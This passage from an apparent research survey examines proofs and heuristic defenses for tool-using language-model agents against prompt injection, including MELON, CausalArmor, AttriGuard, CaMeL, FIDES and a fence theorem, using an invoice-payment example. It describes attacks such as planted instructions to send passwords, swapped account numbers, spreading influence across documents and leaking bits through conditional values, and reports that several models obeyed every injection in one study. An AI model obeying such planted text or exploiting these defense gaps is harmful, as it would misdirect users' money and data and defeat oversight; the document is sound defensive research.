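A certificate for one step usually assumes a limit on the corruption in that step, such as one malicious passage out of ten. An attacker could plant one malicious passage in each of ten searches without exceeding the limit for any step. Limiting the whole run to ten malicious passages would not protect the individual steps, because the attacker could put all ten into a single search, such as the one for the account number.

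A recovery certificate for a step guarantees that the agent takes the same action as it would without an attack, provided the attacker stays within the budget. If this holds at every step, the first action is unchanged, so the agent next receives the same honest material as in an unattacked run. The same reasoning applies to each later step, as long as honest tools always give the same reply to the same call. But every step has to be certified. If each step independently has a 90% chance of being certified, only about 35% of ten-step runs are certified throughout.

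Randomized guarantees have a similar problem even when they cover every step. Sharma's bound for agent memory allowed the attacker's answer to win about 10% of the time. If each of ten steps has an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that the whole run succeeds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Without independence, the defender can only use the union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities. For ten steps that each fail 10% of the time, the sum is 100%, so there is no guarantee. This worst case occurs when exactly one step, chosen at random, fails in every run. Each step then fails 10% of the time, but no run succeeds. If all the failures instead occur in the same runs, 90% of runs succeed.

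| Failure bound per step | Steps | Runs that succeed if failures are independent | Guaranteed by the union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 73% | 70% |
| 10% | 10 | 35% | 0% |
| 1% | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 1% | 50 | 61% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 95% | 95% |

Independence is hard to justify here because the same model reads every document and one attacker may have written several of them. The 35% also holds if each step has at most a 10% chance of failing, whatever happened before it, but that bound would have to cover every situation an attacker could have led the agent into.

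Even within one decision, certifying an action against each of two errors separately may not certify it against both together. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) studies agents that act on records returned by tools, where a record may name the wrong source or contain a slightly outdated number. In its example, the agent may approve a transaction if a credit check gives a risk score of at most 0.60 or a sanctions screen gives a score of at most 0.52. The record shows a credit check with a score of 0.46, and the true score may differ by up to 0.10. If only the score is wrong, the true score is at most 0.56, which is below the credit limit. If only the source is wrong, the score of 0.46 is below the sanctions limit. If both are wrong, the true score could be as high as 0.56, which exceeds the sanctions limit.

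CAGE therefore checks both errors together and does not approve this transaction. Its certificate covers one decision and assumes small errors in otherwise valid records, so it would not cover a fabricated account number. Delattre and colleagues also report that the confidence level of their random-sampling version holds for each decision but not over a long deployment.

### Attackers who adapt between steps

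A certificate can guarantee an agent's final result even if some of its steps are wrong. Researchers have developed such certificates for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a high total reward. In the video game Pong, a wrong move matters much more when the ball is near the agent's paddle than when it is moving away.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who slightly changes the agent's observations, such as the pixels of each new frame. The attacker sees how the agent reacts and can save the changes for the moments that matter most. One budget covers the whole game. If εᵢ is the size of the change at step i, the attacker must satisfy

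√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + εₜ²) ≤ B.

The defense adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Ordinary proofs for noise-based defenses do not apply, because the attacker can react to what the noise did in earlier steps. Kumar and colleagues proved that adapting does not weaken the guarantee. The worst case is the same as for an attacker who spends the whole budget on a single number in the first observation. If the agent wins with probability p when nobody attacks, it wins under any allowed attack with a probability of at least

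Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. For an agent that normally wins 95% of its games, the guarantee is 74% if B equals σ and 36% if B is twice σ.

The defender has to assume a larger budget when the attacker can change more steps, although the number of steps does not appear in this formula. Changing 100 frames by the same amount each takes ten times the budget of changing one frame by that amount. Kumar and colleagues certified a version of Pong that ends after the first goal, typically about 100 steps, and found that their certificates did not scale to the full game. In the short version, the guaranteed average result was better than an undefended agent's measured result under attack. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later obtained tighter bounds for large budgets, especially in the game Freeway.

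This work shows that a proof can cover a whole run, even against an adaptive attacker. But its threat model doesn't fit the invoice example, because the attacker makes small numerical changes to observations, whereas a false account number or an injected sentence replaces the content completely. The defender also estimates p by playing 10,000 games, which would be difficult with real payments. And a guarantee about the average over many runs doesn't ensure that a particular user's payment won't go to a thief.

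No published certificate based on masking or voting appears to cover a complete run of a language-model agent that uses tools. CertVLA, the robot defense, covers whole runs but only against patches in camera images. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) certifies an agent's choice of tool against an attacker who poisons its training data. With 50,000 training examples divided into 500 groups, the attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples in the median test case to change the choice to another valid tool call. Voting works here because many examples teach the same behavior, tool names are easy to compare, and the defender can collect votes without running any tool. But the certificate does not cover text that the agent reads after training.

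Other guarantees for whole runs check actions against stated rules. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes checking formal conditions before and after each action and requiring each step to start from the state in which the previous one ended. The system stops at the first action that breaks a condition. Such a check could prove that the user has enough money for the payment, but not that the account belongs to the printing firm, unless a condition supplied that information. Dongol also proves properties of whole runs, as does *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026). Both limit what untrusted text can influence rather than relying on voting. Dongol's proofs apply only to plans fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text.

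### A bound against modeled attackers

*Quantifying Distributional Robustness of Agentic Tool-Selection* (Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh, 2025) certifies how accurately an agent selects tools, which is narrower than certifying a whole run. In a public tool collection, anyone can publish a tool with a misleading name or description. A search component shortlists tools from the collection, and a language model then reads their descriptions to choose among them.

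Their method, ToolCert, estimates how often the agent chooses correctly under attack:

1. Draw a user request at random.
2. Have another language model write a fixed number of misleading tools and add them to the collection.
3. Let the agent choose. If it chooses correctly, show its choice to the attacking model, which replaces its tools with new ones.
4. Count the trial as a success only if the agent chooses correctly in every round.

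After many trials, a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound on the success rate that holds with 95% confidence. With 100 successes in 100 trials, for example, the bound would be about 97%. But Yeon and colleagues found that the lower bound fell close to zero under the strongest attacks.

The abstract describes the result as the agent's worst-case performance, but the lower bound only covers attacks drawn from the attacking model. Suppose one description always fools the agent, but the attacking model writes it only once in a million attempts. A hundred trials would almost certainly miss it, yet a real attacker who found it could use it every time. A patch certificate would cover it because the proof allows any content, however unlikely.

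Yeon and colleagues' results depend heavily on the choice of attacker. A later version of their paper, *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, renames the method LLMCert-T and reports an upper bound on the agent's success rate. For Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, that bound was 43% when the attacker picked the best of ten separate attempts at a misleading tool, and 20% when the attacker could revise the tools after seeing each of the agent's choices. A lower bound calculated with the weaker attacker would not have held against the stronger one.

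An upper bound doesn't have this weakness. If the agent succeeds at most 20% of the time against one attacker, it cannot do better against the best possible attacker. The later version therefore gives strong evidence that the tested agents are vulnerable. All four models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. They chose correctly between 71% and 77% of the time without an attack, and their upper bounds fell to about 20% after ten rounds of the two strongest attacks. Even when the researchers made sure a correct tool was on the short list, the upper bound was 43%.

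Neither type of bound would establish whether the invoice payment is safe, because the assistant could correctly select the payment tool and then enter the attacker's account number.

### Acting only when several sources agree

The closest counterpart to a certified vote is a rule that the agent may carry out an action only if more than k' separate sources support it, where k' is the largest number of sources the attacker can control. If honest sources never support a wrong action and the system reads them correctly, every action the rule allows is correct, because at least one of the sources supporting it is honest. *On the Solvability of Sound Distributed Verification under Byzantine Faults* (2026) uses the same counting argument for networks in which some computers may send false reports.

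This guarantees that the agent never carries out a wrong action covered by the rule, but not that it acts at all. To ensure that it still acts under attack, at least k' + 1 honest sources must remain after the attacker has corrupted k' others. If all honest sources state the correct value, the total number N must satisfy

N > 2k'.

With k' = 1 and two sources, the agent pays if the sources agree and refuses otherwise. With three sources, it can pay the right account even if one is false. Pandey and colleagues derive the same threshold and prove that no safe rule can do better when the sources are independent.

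If the attacker may control even one source, k' + 1 is at least 2, so at least two sources must give the same account number before the agent pays the invoice. Only one email gives the number, so the agent refuses to pay even when no one has attacked it.

A cleverer rule could not fix this, just as it could not for the email that gave two days for the same meeting. The agent sees the same evidence whether the account in the email is the firm's or the attacker's, so any rule that lets it pay the genuine invoice also lets it pay the false one. Pandey and colleagues prove more generally that a safe system may execute an action only if no other action is consistent with the evidence and the attacker's budget.

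The payment can go ahead only if the operator trusts some information outside the attacker's reach. Pandey and colleagues require the account to match the payee's name at the bank and to appear on a list of accounts approved when the supplier was registered. The bank's check alone would not be enough, because a thief could open an account under a matching name. With the list, the payment's safety depends on how carefully someone approved the account rather than on a vote.

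The agent must also settle which transaction it is carrying out before it reads untrusted text. Otherwise an attacker could steer it to a different invoice whose account number is correct and well supported. Every detail of the payment would be accurate, but the user never asked for the payment.

### What counts as a separate source?

The invoice email, its PDF attachment and a later message confirming the account number may all come from the printing firm's mailbox. A thief with the mailbox password controls all three, so they count as one source. Pandey and colleagues therefore count the smallest number of parties an attacker would have to control to alter or remove all the evidence. If a national sanctions list merely copies a United Nations list, the two count as one, because corrupting the UN list corrupts both.

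Adding more agents doesn't help certify an action if they rely on the same evidence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that a system should count separate paths to the evidence instead of the number of agents that approve an action. Three assistants that approve a payment after reading the same email count as one source. *ClawSafety* (2026) illustrates the risk of trusting sources that aren't independent. In its tests, an assistant flagged a changed payment detail as possible fraud because one email disagreed with five other files. When the researchers planted the same false detail in five places, the attack succeeded.

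Independent sources are uncommon even in well-documented areas. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organizations on sanctions lists and found that about three quarters had only one apparent authority behind their listing, while about 15% had three or more. They also examined 450 software packages. For 16% of them, three independent sources seemed to show where the package came from, but two of the three always depended on GitHub, so no package had more than two. These counts are upper limits, since the remaining sources may share dependencies that the researchers could not see.

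When enough separate sources exist, the rule can protect an agent whose model follows injected instructions. Pandey and colleagues gave five models payment tasks with five source documents each and corrupted one document in 54 of 80 tasks. Every model except Claude Opus 4.8 followed every injection when reading the corrupted document. Agents based on those four models made the wrong payment in 72% to 100% of attacks when they read all the documents together. When the system read each document separately and applied the rule, it made no wrong payments with any model and refused at most 4% of the payments in unattacked tasks. Pandey and colleagues note that such a defense would refuse to act throughout the AgentDojo benchmark, which provides only one source for each fact.

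## What do agent defenses that mask and re-run the input guarantee?

A defense with a proof based on masking or voting would stop an agent from paying an invoice whose account number appears in only one email. Three recent defenses can sometimes allow such a payment because they are designed to provide less than a proof. They change part of the input, run a model on it again, and use the difference to judge whether planted text caused an action. All three stopped nearly every attack in their main tests, but none is guaranteed to stop every allowed attack, although one paper has "provable" in its title and another contains a theorem.

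### Replacing the user's task

If planted text has taken over an agent, the agent's next action should depend on that text and no longer on the user's request. In *MELON* (2025), Zhu, Yang and colleagues turn this idea into a test, which they repeat at every step:

1. The agent reads the user's task, its own past actions and all tool outputs so far, and proposes its next tool calls.
2. The defender runs the same model on the tool outputs alone, with a neutral task in place of the user's. The neutral task is to summarize the text, but to follow any instructions in it first.
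3. The defender adds the tool calls from this masked run to a list without executing them.
4. If a call from step 1 closely resembles any call on the list, the defender raises an alarm and stops the agent. Otherwise the agent goes ahead.

Suppose a user asks for a summary of the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In the masked run, the agent follows that instruction and proposes a call to send them. The defense raises an alarm if the agent proposes the same call in the original run. If the agent ignores the instruction there, no calls match and it can finish the summary.

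The list is necessary because the masked run has no other task, so it may carry out the planted instruction several steps before the agent does. Zhu and colleagues compare only tool calls because the accompanying text can differ even when the calls match. When they compared whole responses instead, the success rate of their strongest attack on GPT-4o rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

The main test used 629 attack cases from AgentDojo, each with the injection worded in four standard ways. Averaged over the four wordings, attacks on an undefended GPT-4o agent succeeded 16.06% of the time, and the agent completed 69.08% of the users' tasks. MELON lowered attack success to 0.24% and also lowered task completion to 58.78%. With an augmented version of MELON, which repeats the user's task after each tool output, 0.32% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 68.72% of tasks. Without an attack, it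 completed 76.29%, compared with 80.41% for the undefended agent.

MELON raised false alarms on 9.28% of unattacked tasks, including AgentDojo's version of the invoice payment. The bill contains an instruction to transfer the money to a certain account, so the agent proposes the same payment in the masked run as in the original run. Zhu and colleagues argue that such alarms are justified because the user has told the agent to follow unverified instructions, but the bill still goes unpaid.

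### What is provable about MELON?

The proof concerns an extended version of MELON with n different neutral tasks, such as checking grammar or translating. Each masked run produces a similarity score between 0 and 1, and the alarm sounds if the average score is above a threshold θ. Let μ₁ be the expected score when an attack has succeeded, and μ₀ the expected score when there is no attack. If μ₀ < θ < μ₁, a standard bound on averages of independent numbers, Hoeffding's inequality, gives

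probability of missing an attack ≤ exp(−2n(μ₁ − θ)²).

The bound on false alarms is the same with θ − μ₀ in place of μ₁ − θ. If μ₁ is 0.7, θ is 0.5 and n is 100, the probability of missing an attack is at most e⁻⁸, or about 0.03%. (The paper gives 0.018% for this example, which is an arithmetic slip.)

The bound does not hold for every attacker, because μ₁ depends on what the attacker writes. Suppose 70% of attacks score 1 with every neutral task and the other 30% score 0. The average over attacks is 0.7, as in the example, but the detector misses 30% of them however many neutral tasks it uses. The scores for one attack all depend on the same planted text, so they are independent only once that text is fixed. The bound must then use the expected score for that text. If that score is 0.3, then by the same inequality the detector flags the attack at most 0.03% of the time, and adding neutral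 tasks would make detection even less likely.

Ruling out such texts would require proving that a hijacked action never depends on the user's task. Zhu and colleagues present this independence only as an observation about successful attacks. It can fail when planted text changes how the agent carries out the user's own request. For example, a false account number affects an agent that is about to pay a bill, but an agent summarizing a document may have no payment to make and so would not produce a matching call.

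In the experiments, attacks also succeeded without producing a match. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that evaded MELON on three models. In 48 of them, the attacker aimed to influence the agent's written reply, such as by persuading the user to buy something expensive, so there was no tool call to compare. In another ten, the agent reused information it had already fetched, whereas the masked run fetched it again. They report no experiment with the extended version, which would need 100 masked runs at every step to reach the 0.03% in the example.

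### Removing one document at a time

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, remove the untrusted text instead, one tool output at a time. They run the test only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. For the user's request and for each tool output, they compute

influence = log P(action, given everything) − log P(action, given everything except this part),

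where P is the probability that a language model assigns to the proposed action. Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, stands in for the agent's own. By default, the defense flags any tool output with more influence than the user's request. A stricter setting also flags outputs with slightly less.

Suppose the model gives a proposed transfer a probability of 0.8. The probability falls to 0.6 without the user's request and to 0.001 without a certain email. The request has an influence of log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.3, and the email has an influence of log(0.8/0.001), or about 6.7. The defense flags the email, and another language model rewrites it to remove any instructions. The defense also deletes the reasoning the agent wrote after reading the email, which may repeat the attacker's instructions. The agent then chooses again, and the system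 executes the new choice without another test.

A legitimate invoice would probably produce similar numbers, because a model can hardly guess an account number it has not seen. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Influence Is Not Authority*, using their own reconstruction of the score. They built 24 pairs of cases in which the user had authorized the same action, but a necessary detail, such as an account number, came from the user in one case and from a legitimate tool in the other. In all 24 pairs, the score made the action look more like an attack when the detail came from the tool. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorized one. With the threshold set to flag no authorized actions, the score caught only 25.0% of the unauthorized ones with one scoring model and 37.5% with another.

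CausalArmor does not block a flagged payment. The honest invoice still gets paid only if the rewritten email keeps the account number, and the rewriting model cannot verify that the number is genuine.

### A theorem about what happens after cleaning

CausalArmor's theorem limits the probability that an agent takes any malicious privileged action during a run of T steps. It assumes that each step has one right action and M malicious ones, and that two conditions hold at every step:

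- With the cleaned tool outputs removed, the log probability of the right action exceeds that of every malicious action by at least β, where β is positive.
- The cleaned tool outputs have less influence toward every malicious action than toward the right one, by at least γ, where γ is also positive.

The probability of a successful attack is then at most

T × M × exp(−(β + γ)).

Kim and colleagues prove this by adding the two differences, which shows that the right action is at least exp(β + γ) times as probable as any malicious one. They then sum the probabilities of all malicious actions over all steps. For ten steps and five malicious actions, the bound is 1% if the right action is 5,000 times as probable as each malicious one. If it is only 20 times as probable, the bound is above 100% and guarantees nothing.

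The paper takes M to be the number of malicious tools, but a payment to a thief uses the same tool as a payment to the printing firm. Counting each possible payment separately would make M very large. With ten billion possible account numbers, a 1% bound for a single step would require the right payment to be a trillion times as probable as each wrong one.

An attacker can affect both conditions. β depends on everything that remains after the cleaned outputs are removed, including any planted text the test failed to flag. γ depends on how well a language model cleans text the attacker wrote. If the test misses an attack and flags nothing, there is no cleaned text and both influences are zero. The condition on γ then cannot hold, so the theorem doesn't apply.

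CausalArmor can miss an attack even in principle, because removing one output at a time cannot reveal influence that several outputs share. If two documents support the same malicious action, removing either one may change little because the other remains. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread influence this way but consider it difficult in practice, because attacks in ordinary language usually need one decisive passage. CausalArmor stopped the multi-step attacks they tried.

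Kim and colleagues support the two conditions by showing that the tested models usually complete tasks correctly without an attack, and that cleaning sharply reduces the influence of planted text in AgentDojo. These results cover only those models and attacks, so they don't establish β and γ for every text an attacker could write. Kim and colleagues also recommend keeping the scoring model secret or changing it regularly, whereas a patch certificate remains valid even when the attacker knows the whole defense. They advise against relying on CausalArmor alone.

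### Weakening the documents

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the user's task and the agent's past actions in the second run but rewrites the tool outputs to make them less commanding. A language model turns code-like structures into plain sentences and rewrites commands as descriptions of what the text says. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text says the report should be sent. A stricter setting also removes reasons that make an action seem necessary.

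The system executes a tool call only if it also appears in the second run. If both runs call the same tool with different details, another language model decides whether the call fits the user's task. If a call fails the test, the agent receives an empty result and a warning, and can continue its task.

A match therefore has the opposite meaning in MELON and AttriGuard. MELON treats a call as suspicious if the agent would make it without the user's task, while AttriGuard treats a call as legitimate if the agent would still make it after the commanding tone is removed from the documents.

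AttriGuard can let the honest invoice through because the rewritten email still states the account number, but it can let a false number through for the same reason. An attacker who changes the number doesn't need to give the agent a command, since the user has already asked it to pay. He et al. exclude cases in which the user lets untrusted text fully determine an action or a critical detail, and they removed 62 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases as outside the defense's scope. They state that AttriGuard is not provably robust.

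Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on the same 24 authorized actions and an unauthorized counterpart of each. It blocked 47.1% of the authorized calls and 36.3% of the unauthorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Many unauthorized calls matched the second run exactly, so they passed without further review.

AttriGuard did better over whole runs. On 14 tasks with a conflicting instruction in the tool output, the unauthorized outcome occurred in 24.3% of runs without the defense and 2.9% with it. In 12 of the 13 runs where it blocked the unauthorized action, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. But in all nine runs where it blocked an authorized action, the user didn't get the intended outcome. In the version tested, some blocks switched off the check for the next batch of tool calls, and 18 of 168 privileged calls went through unchecked.

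### Results on the same attack

Kim and colleagues compared their defense with MELON on AgentDojo, and He and colleagues did the same with theirs. Both used Gemini 2.5 Flash and an injection disguised as an important message from the user. The table shows their results, with times relative to the undefended agent. Kim and colleagues measured the times without an attack, and He and colleagues measured them under a different injection.

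| Defense | Tested by | Attack success | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Kim and colleagues | 32.5% | 32.5% | 53.6% | 1.0 |
| MELON | Kim and colleagues | 0.5% | 13.8% | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| CausalArmor | Kim and colleagues | 0.6% | 50.9% | 56.3% | 1.3 |
| None | He and colleagues | 33.0% | 31.3% | 57.6% | 1.0 |
| MELON | He and colleagues | 0.2% | 21.4% | 54.4% | 1.4 |
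| AttriGuard | He and colleagues | 0.0% | 50.0% | 67.4% | 2.8 |

The three defenses stop about the same number of these attacks. They differ more in how often the agent still completes the user's task, because MELON ends the run when it raises an alarm, while the other two let the agent continue. CausalArmor is the fastest because it usually needs only one batch of calculations by a small model and calls the cleaning model only after a flag. MELON roughly doubles the number of calls to the agent's model. AttriGuard also runs that model twice at each step and rewrites every new tool output.

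Results on other models and benchmarks vary more. Zhu and colleagues measured an average attack success rate of 1.27% for MELON with Llama 3.3 70B, while a study by He and colleagues measured 10.46% with the same model but a partly different set of attacks and tasks. In online-shop tasks from another benchmark, DoomArena, CausalArmor cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%.

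AttriGuard stopped every standard attack in AgentDojo, but on Agent Security Bench 17% to 52% of attacks still succeeded on average, depending on the model. He et al. attribute this mainly to cases where the user had asked for the sensitive action, which the benchmark still counts as a successful attack.

*MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published injection defenses, including MELON, against adaptive attacks and found that none combined strong security with strong task performance.

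### A signal or a proof

Double masking also removes parts of the input and compares the outputs, but its certificate depends on a condition that the defender can check on the clean input without knowing the attack. When the condition holds, the certificate covers every text that fits under a mask.

None of the three agent defenses has a condition of this kind. MELON masks the user's task, the part of the input the attacker cannot change, and leaves the planted text in both runs. AttriGuard's second run uses a rewritten version of the planted text, so the attacker's wording can still influence the result.

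CausalArmor comes closest to double masking. If the attack is confined to one tool output, one of the copies it scores contains no planted text. But CausalArmor uses that copy only to compute an influence score, which it compares with the score from a copy that still contains the attack. The agent then makes its final choice from an input that contains either the original planted text or a cleaned version of it.

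A defender could turn this test into a proof by executing an action only if the agent still chooses it no matter which tool outputs are removed, up to the number the attacker may control. Like the rule that several sources must agree, this rule would block the invoice payment even when the email is genuine.

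## What can be proved if untrusted text is kept from choosing actions?

A defender who masks an image has to allow for every possible patch location. A defender against prompt injection can often tell which text is untrusted, because the software that fetches an email or a web page can label it as coming from outside. The software can then hide all of that text from the model that chooses the agent's actions, so the protection does not depend on the length of the injection. Several recent designs use this to guarantee that planted text cannot add an action to the agent's plan. They don't guarantee that the agent acts on true information, and they work poorly on tasks where the agent must read something before it can decide what to do.

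### A program written before the agent reads anything

Most of these designs extend the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. It splits the agent's work between two language models. The privileged model reads the user's request and can call tools, but it never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the privileged model can pass to a tool without reading their contents.

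CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns this pattern into a small programming system. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. For the invoice payment, the program could have three steps:

1. Find the latest email from the printing firm.
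2. Ask the quarantined model for the amount and the account number in that email.
3. Pay that amount into that account.

If an attacker adds an instruction to forward the user's passwords, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything and the quarantined model cannot call tools. But the attacker can still change the account number. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a short piece of code called a policy checks these records and allows or denies the call. A policy could deny payments to any account number taken from an email, which would stop the attacker but also block payment of the genuine invoice.

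According to Dongol, CaMeL's designers argued for its security from its design but did not prove it. Garby and colleagues have since modeled the quarantine in a formal language with a noninterference theorem, which states that inputs of one kind, such as untrusted text, cannot affect outputs of another kind, such as trusted values. In their example, a recipient's address that the quarantined model extracts from an email still counts as untrusted when it reaches the outgoing message.

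Dongol also found a gap in CaMeL-style records that follow only the data. Suppose a program sends an outsider 1 or 0, depending on how the quarantined model answers a question. Both numbers are harmless constants, so the message passes the check. But an attacker who controls the answer can make it depend on the user's private notes, so that the number reveals one bit about them. CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this gap by also recording the conditions that led to each value, but Dongol's proofs don't cover it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that features CaMeL inherits from Python, such as error handling, prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

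### Labels that limit the next action

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) proposes FIDES, which lets the planning model choose its actions one at a time. Every piece of data carries an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it. Text derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result.

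Software checks these labels before each tool call. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision rests on trusted data. It may send information only to people on the list of readers.

An ordinary agent could do little under these rules, because once it read one email, everything in its context would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore puts untrusted tool output in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, a quarantined model writes the summary and the planning model sends it without reading it. The decision to send and the colleague's address both come from the user, so a policy can allow the call even though the message body is untrusted.

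Sometimes the agent needs information from the untrusted text, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. The planning model can send the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and receive the answer. A single "yes" cannot contain an instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it. An attacker could still write an email that produces a "yes" and causes the agent to create an unwanted meeting.

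Costa and colleagues prove that label checks of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, meaning private data never flows directly into anything the attacker can see. The theorem doesn't cover what an attacker can infer from the agent's choice of calls, the same kind of gap that Dongol found in CaMeL-style records. Costa and colleagues consider a stronger guarantee impractical because it would forbid almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something private.

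Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against the undefended agent, 152 attacks succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES with its policies, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none were real. They had labeled as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks use, so the result shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how easily someone could label a real company's data.

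The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there was no attack. The last row gives the percentage of tasks in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads.

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Policies without variables | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |
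| Tasks that depend on the data | 5.0 | 10.0 | 43.8 | 42.9 |

Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to block. The loss in travel occurred because GPT-4o often mixed up the variables. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

### Passing only numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, build whole agents around restricted answers. The quarantined model may return only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list fixed in advance. A long series of numbers could spell out a sentence, so they also limit how many values it may return. The first two of their three agents use GPT-4o and the third uses GPT-5.2. In the last two columns of the table, the first figure is for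 an ordinary agent and the second for the protected one.

| Agent | What the privileged model receives | Tasks completed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Scheduling by email | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% / 91.0% | 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | File and line numbers, and categories of bug | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

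Restricting the answers didn't reduce performance in the first two cases because the agent needed only a score or a time slot. The third agent succeeded about a third less often because a bug report contains explanations and examples that don't fit into line numbers and categories.

This design would have suited Cline's issue-sorting agent well. A quarantined model without tools could have read each title and returned one category from a list. The title that told the agent to install a package could then have caused an issue to be miscategorized, but it could not have caused a command to run.

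### Masking the untrusted parts of a web page

A web agent has to see a page before it can plan, and most pages mix the owner's content with text from strangers. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) separates the two using the page's structure, which usually puts reviews, comments and advertisements in recognizable elements. The system replaces each untrusted element with a labeled placeholder before the agent sees the page. The agent can ask a quarantined model about a hidden element, but the answer must be a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a list. The agent can ask at most five questions about each element, and a list can have at most ten options, which makes it hard to extract text letter by letter.

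This method masks input as PatchCleanser does, but the defender knows what to hide, so one masked view is enough no matter how much of the page the attacker controls. Unlike CaMeL, it lets the agent choose each step after seeing the trusted parts of the page.

On ten purpose-built websites with 100 tasks, masking preserved the completion rates of three current models and raised the typical cost by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84. The agents also completed most of 41 task types on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. Some tasks need free text from a hidden element, such as a contributor's name. When the quarantined model could return text that the user had approved, the agents did as well as undefended ones.

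The guarantee assumes an honest site owner and a correct label on every element. Labeling a large site by hand took only 15 to 30 rules. For sites without labels, Nikolić and colleagues had a language model infer them from a copy of the page with all text removed, so that planted text could not influence the labeling. The model missed no type of untrusted element on Reddit, but such misses made up 5.8% of the comparison on Booking.com and 8.5% on GitLab. The guarantee therefore fails on those two sites when the inferred labels are used.

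They also tested the effect of a single masking error. With 12 attack goals on GitLab, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended agent, never with correct masking, and 6% of the time when the element containing the attack was left visible. This low rate reflects how well one model resisted these 12 attacks and does not prove anything about stronger attacks.

### The fence theorem

A simpler measure is to take tools away from an agent once it has read untrusted text. Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, proves what this can achieve. It compares the real agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing about the user's private data that they couldn't have learned from the reference agent.

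This comparison doesn't count information that the agent is supposed to share as a leak. If a user has told an assistant to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who obtains the calendar through an injection learns nothing that an honest request wouldn't have revealed. If the injection also obtains her password reset code, that counts as a leak.

An injection can make Dongol's email summarizer leak its user's account number by fetching the attacker's web page, even though its plan includes no web fetches. A fence revokes the fetching tool as soon as the summarizer reads the email. The model may still try to fetch the page, but a monitor denies the call.

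The fence theorem states that, for every plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted text, the real agent leaks nothing that the reference agent doesn't, under these conditions:

- The fence revokes every tool that an injection can call, at the first untrusted read, and nothing later restores those tools.
- Each injection causes a single tool call. It does not run a program or overwrite the plan's data.
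- The model obeys injections on a schedule fixed in advance, which does not depend on private data or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor denies.

In outline, the proof is that the model has no injection to obey before the first untrusted read, and afterwards the monitor silently denies every injected call, so the plan continues where it was. The attacker therefore sees exactly the messages that the reference agent would have sent. Dongol checked the full proof with the proof assistant Isabelle. For agents that run indefinitely, the proof also requires that the model does not go on obeying injections forever.

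The agent has to give up its tools early. If it reads the email, looks up a secret and only then gives up its tools, an injection in the email can use them in the meantime. Even if the agent gives them up immediately after reading the email, there is a moment in which the model can send something it remembers from an earlier session.

The summarizer loses nothing, because its plan never fetches a page. An assistant that must answer the email would lose its ability to send. The theorem doesn't account for this loss, because the reference agent loses the same tool. A monitor that blocked every call would also count as secure. The user could instead approve each reply. Dongol shows that approving the exact text is secure against an attacker who cannot see timing. Permission to send one message of any content is not enough, because an injected message can use that permission first.

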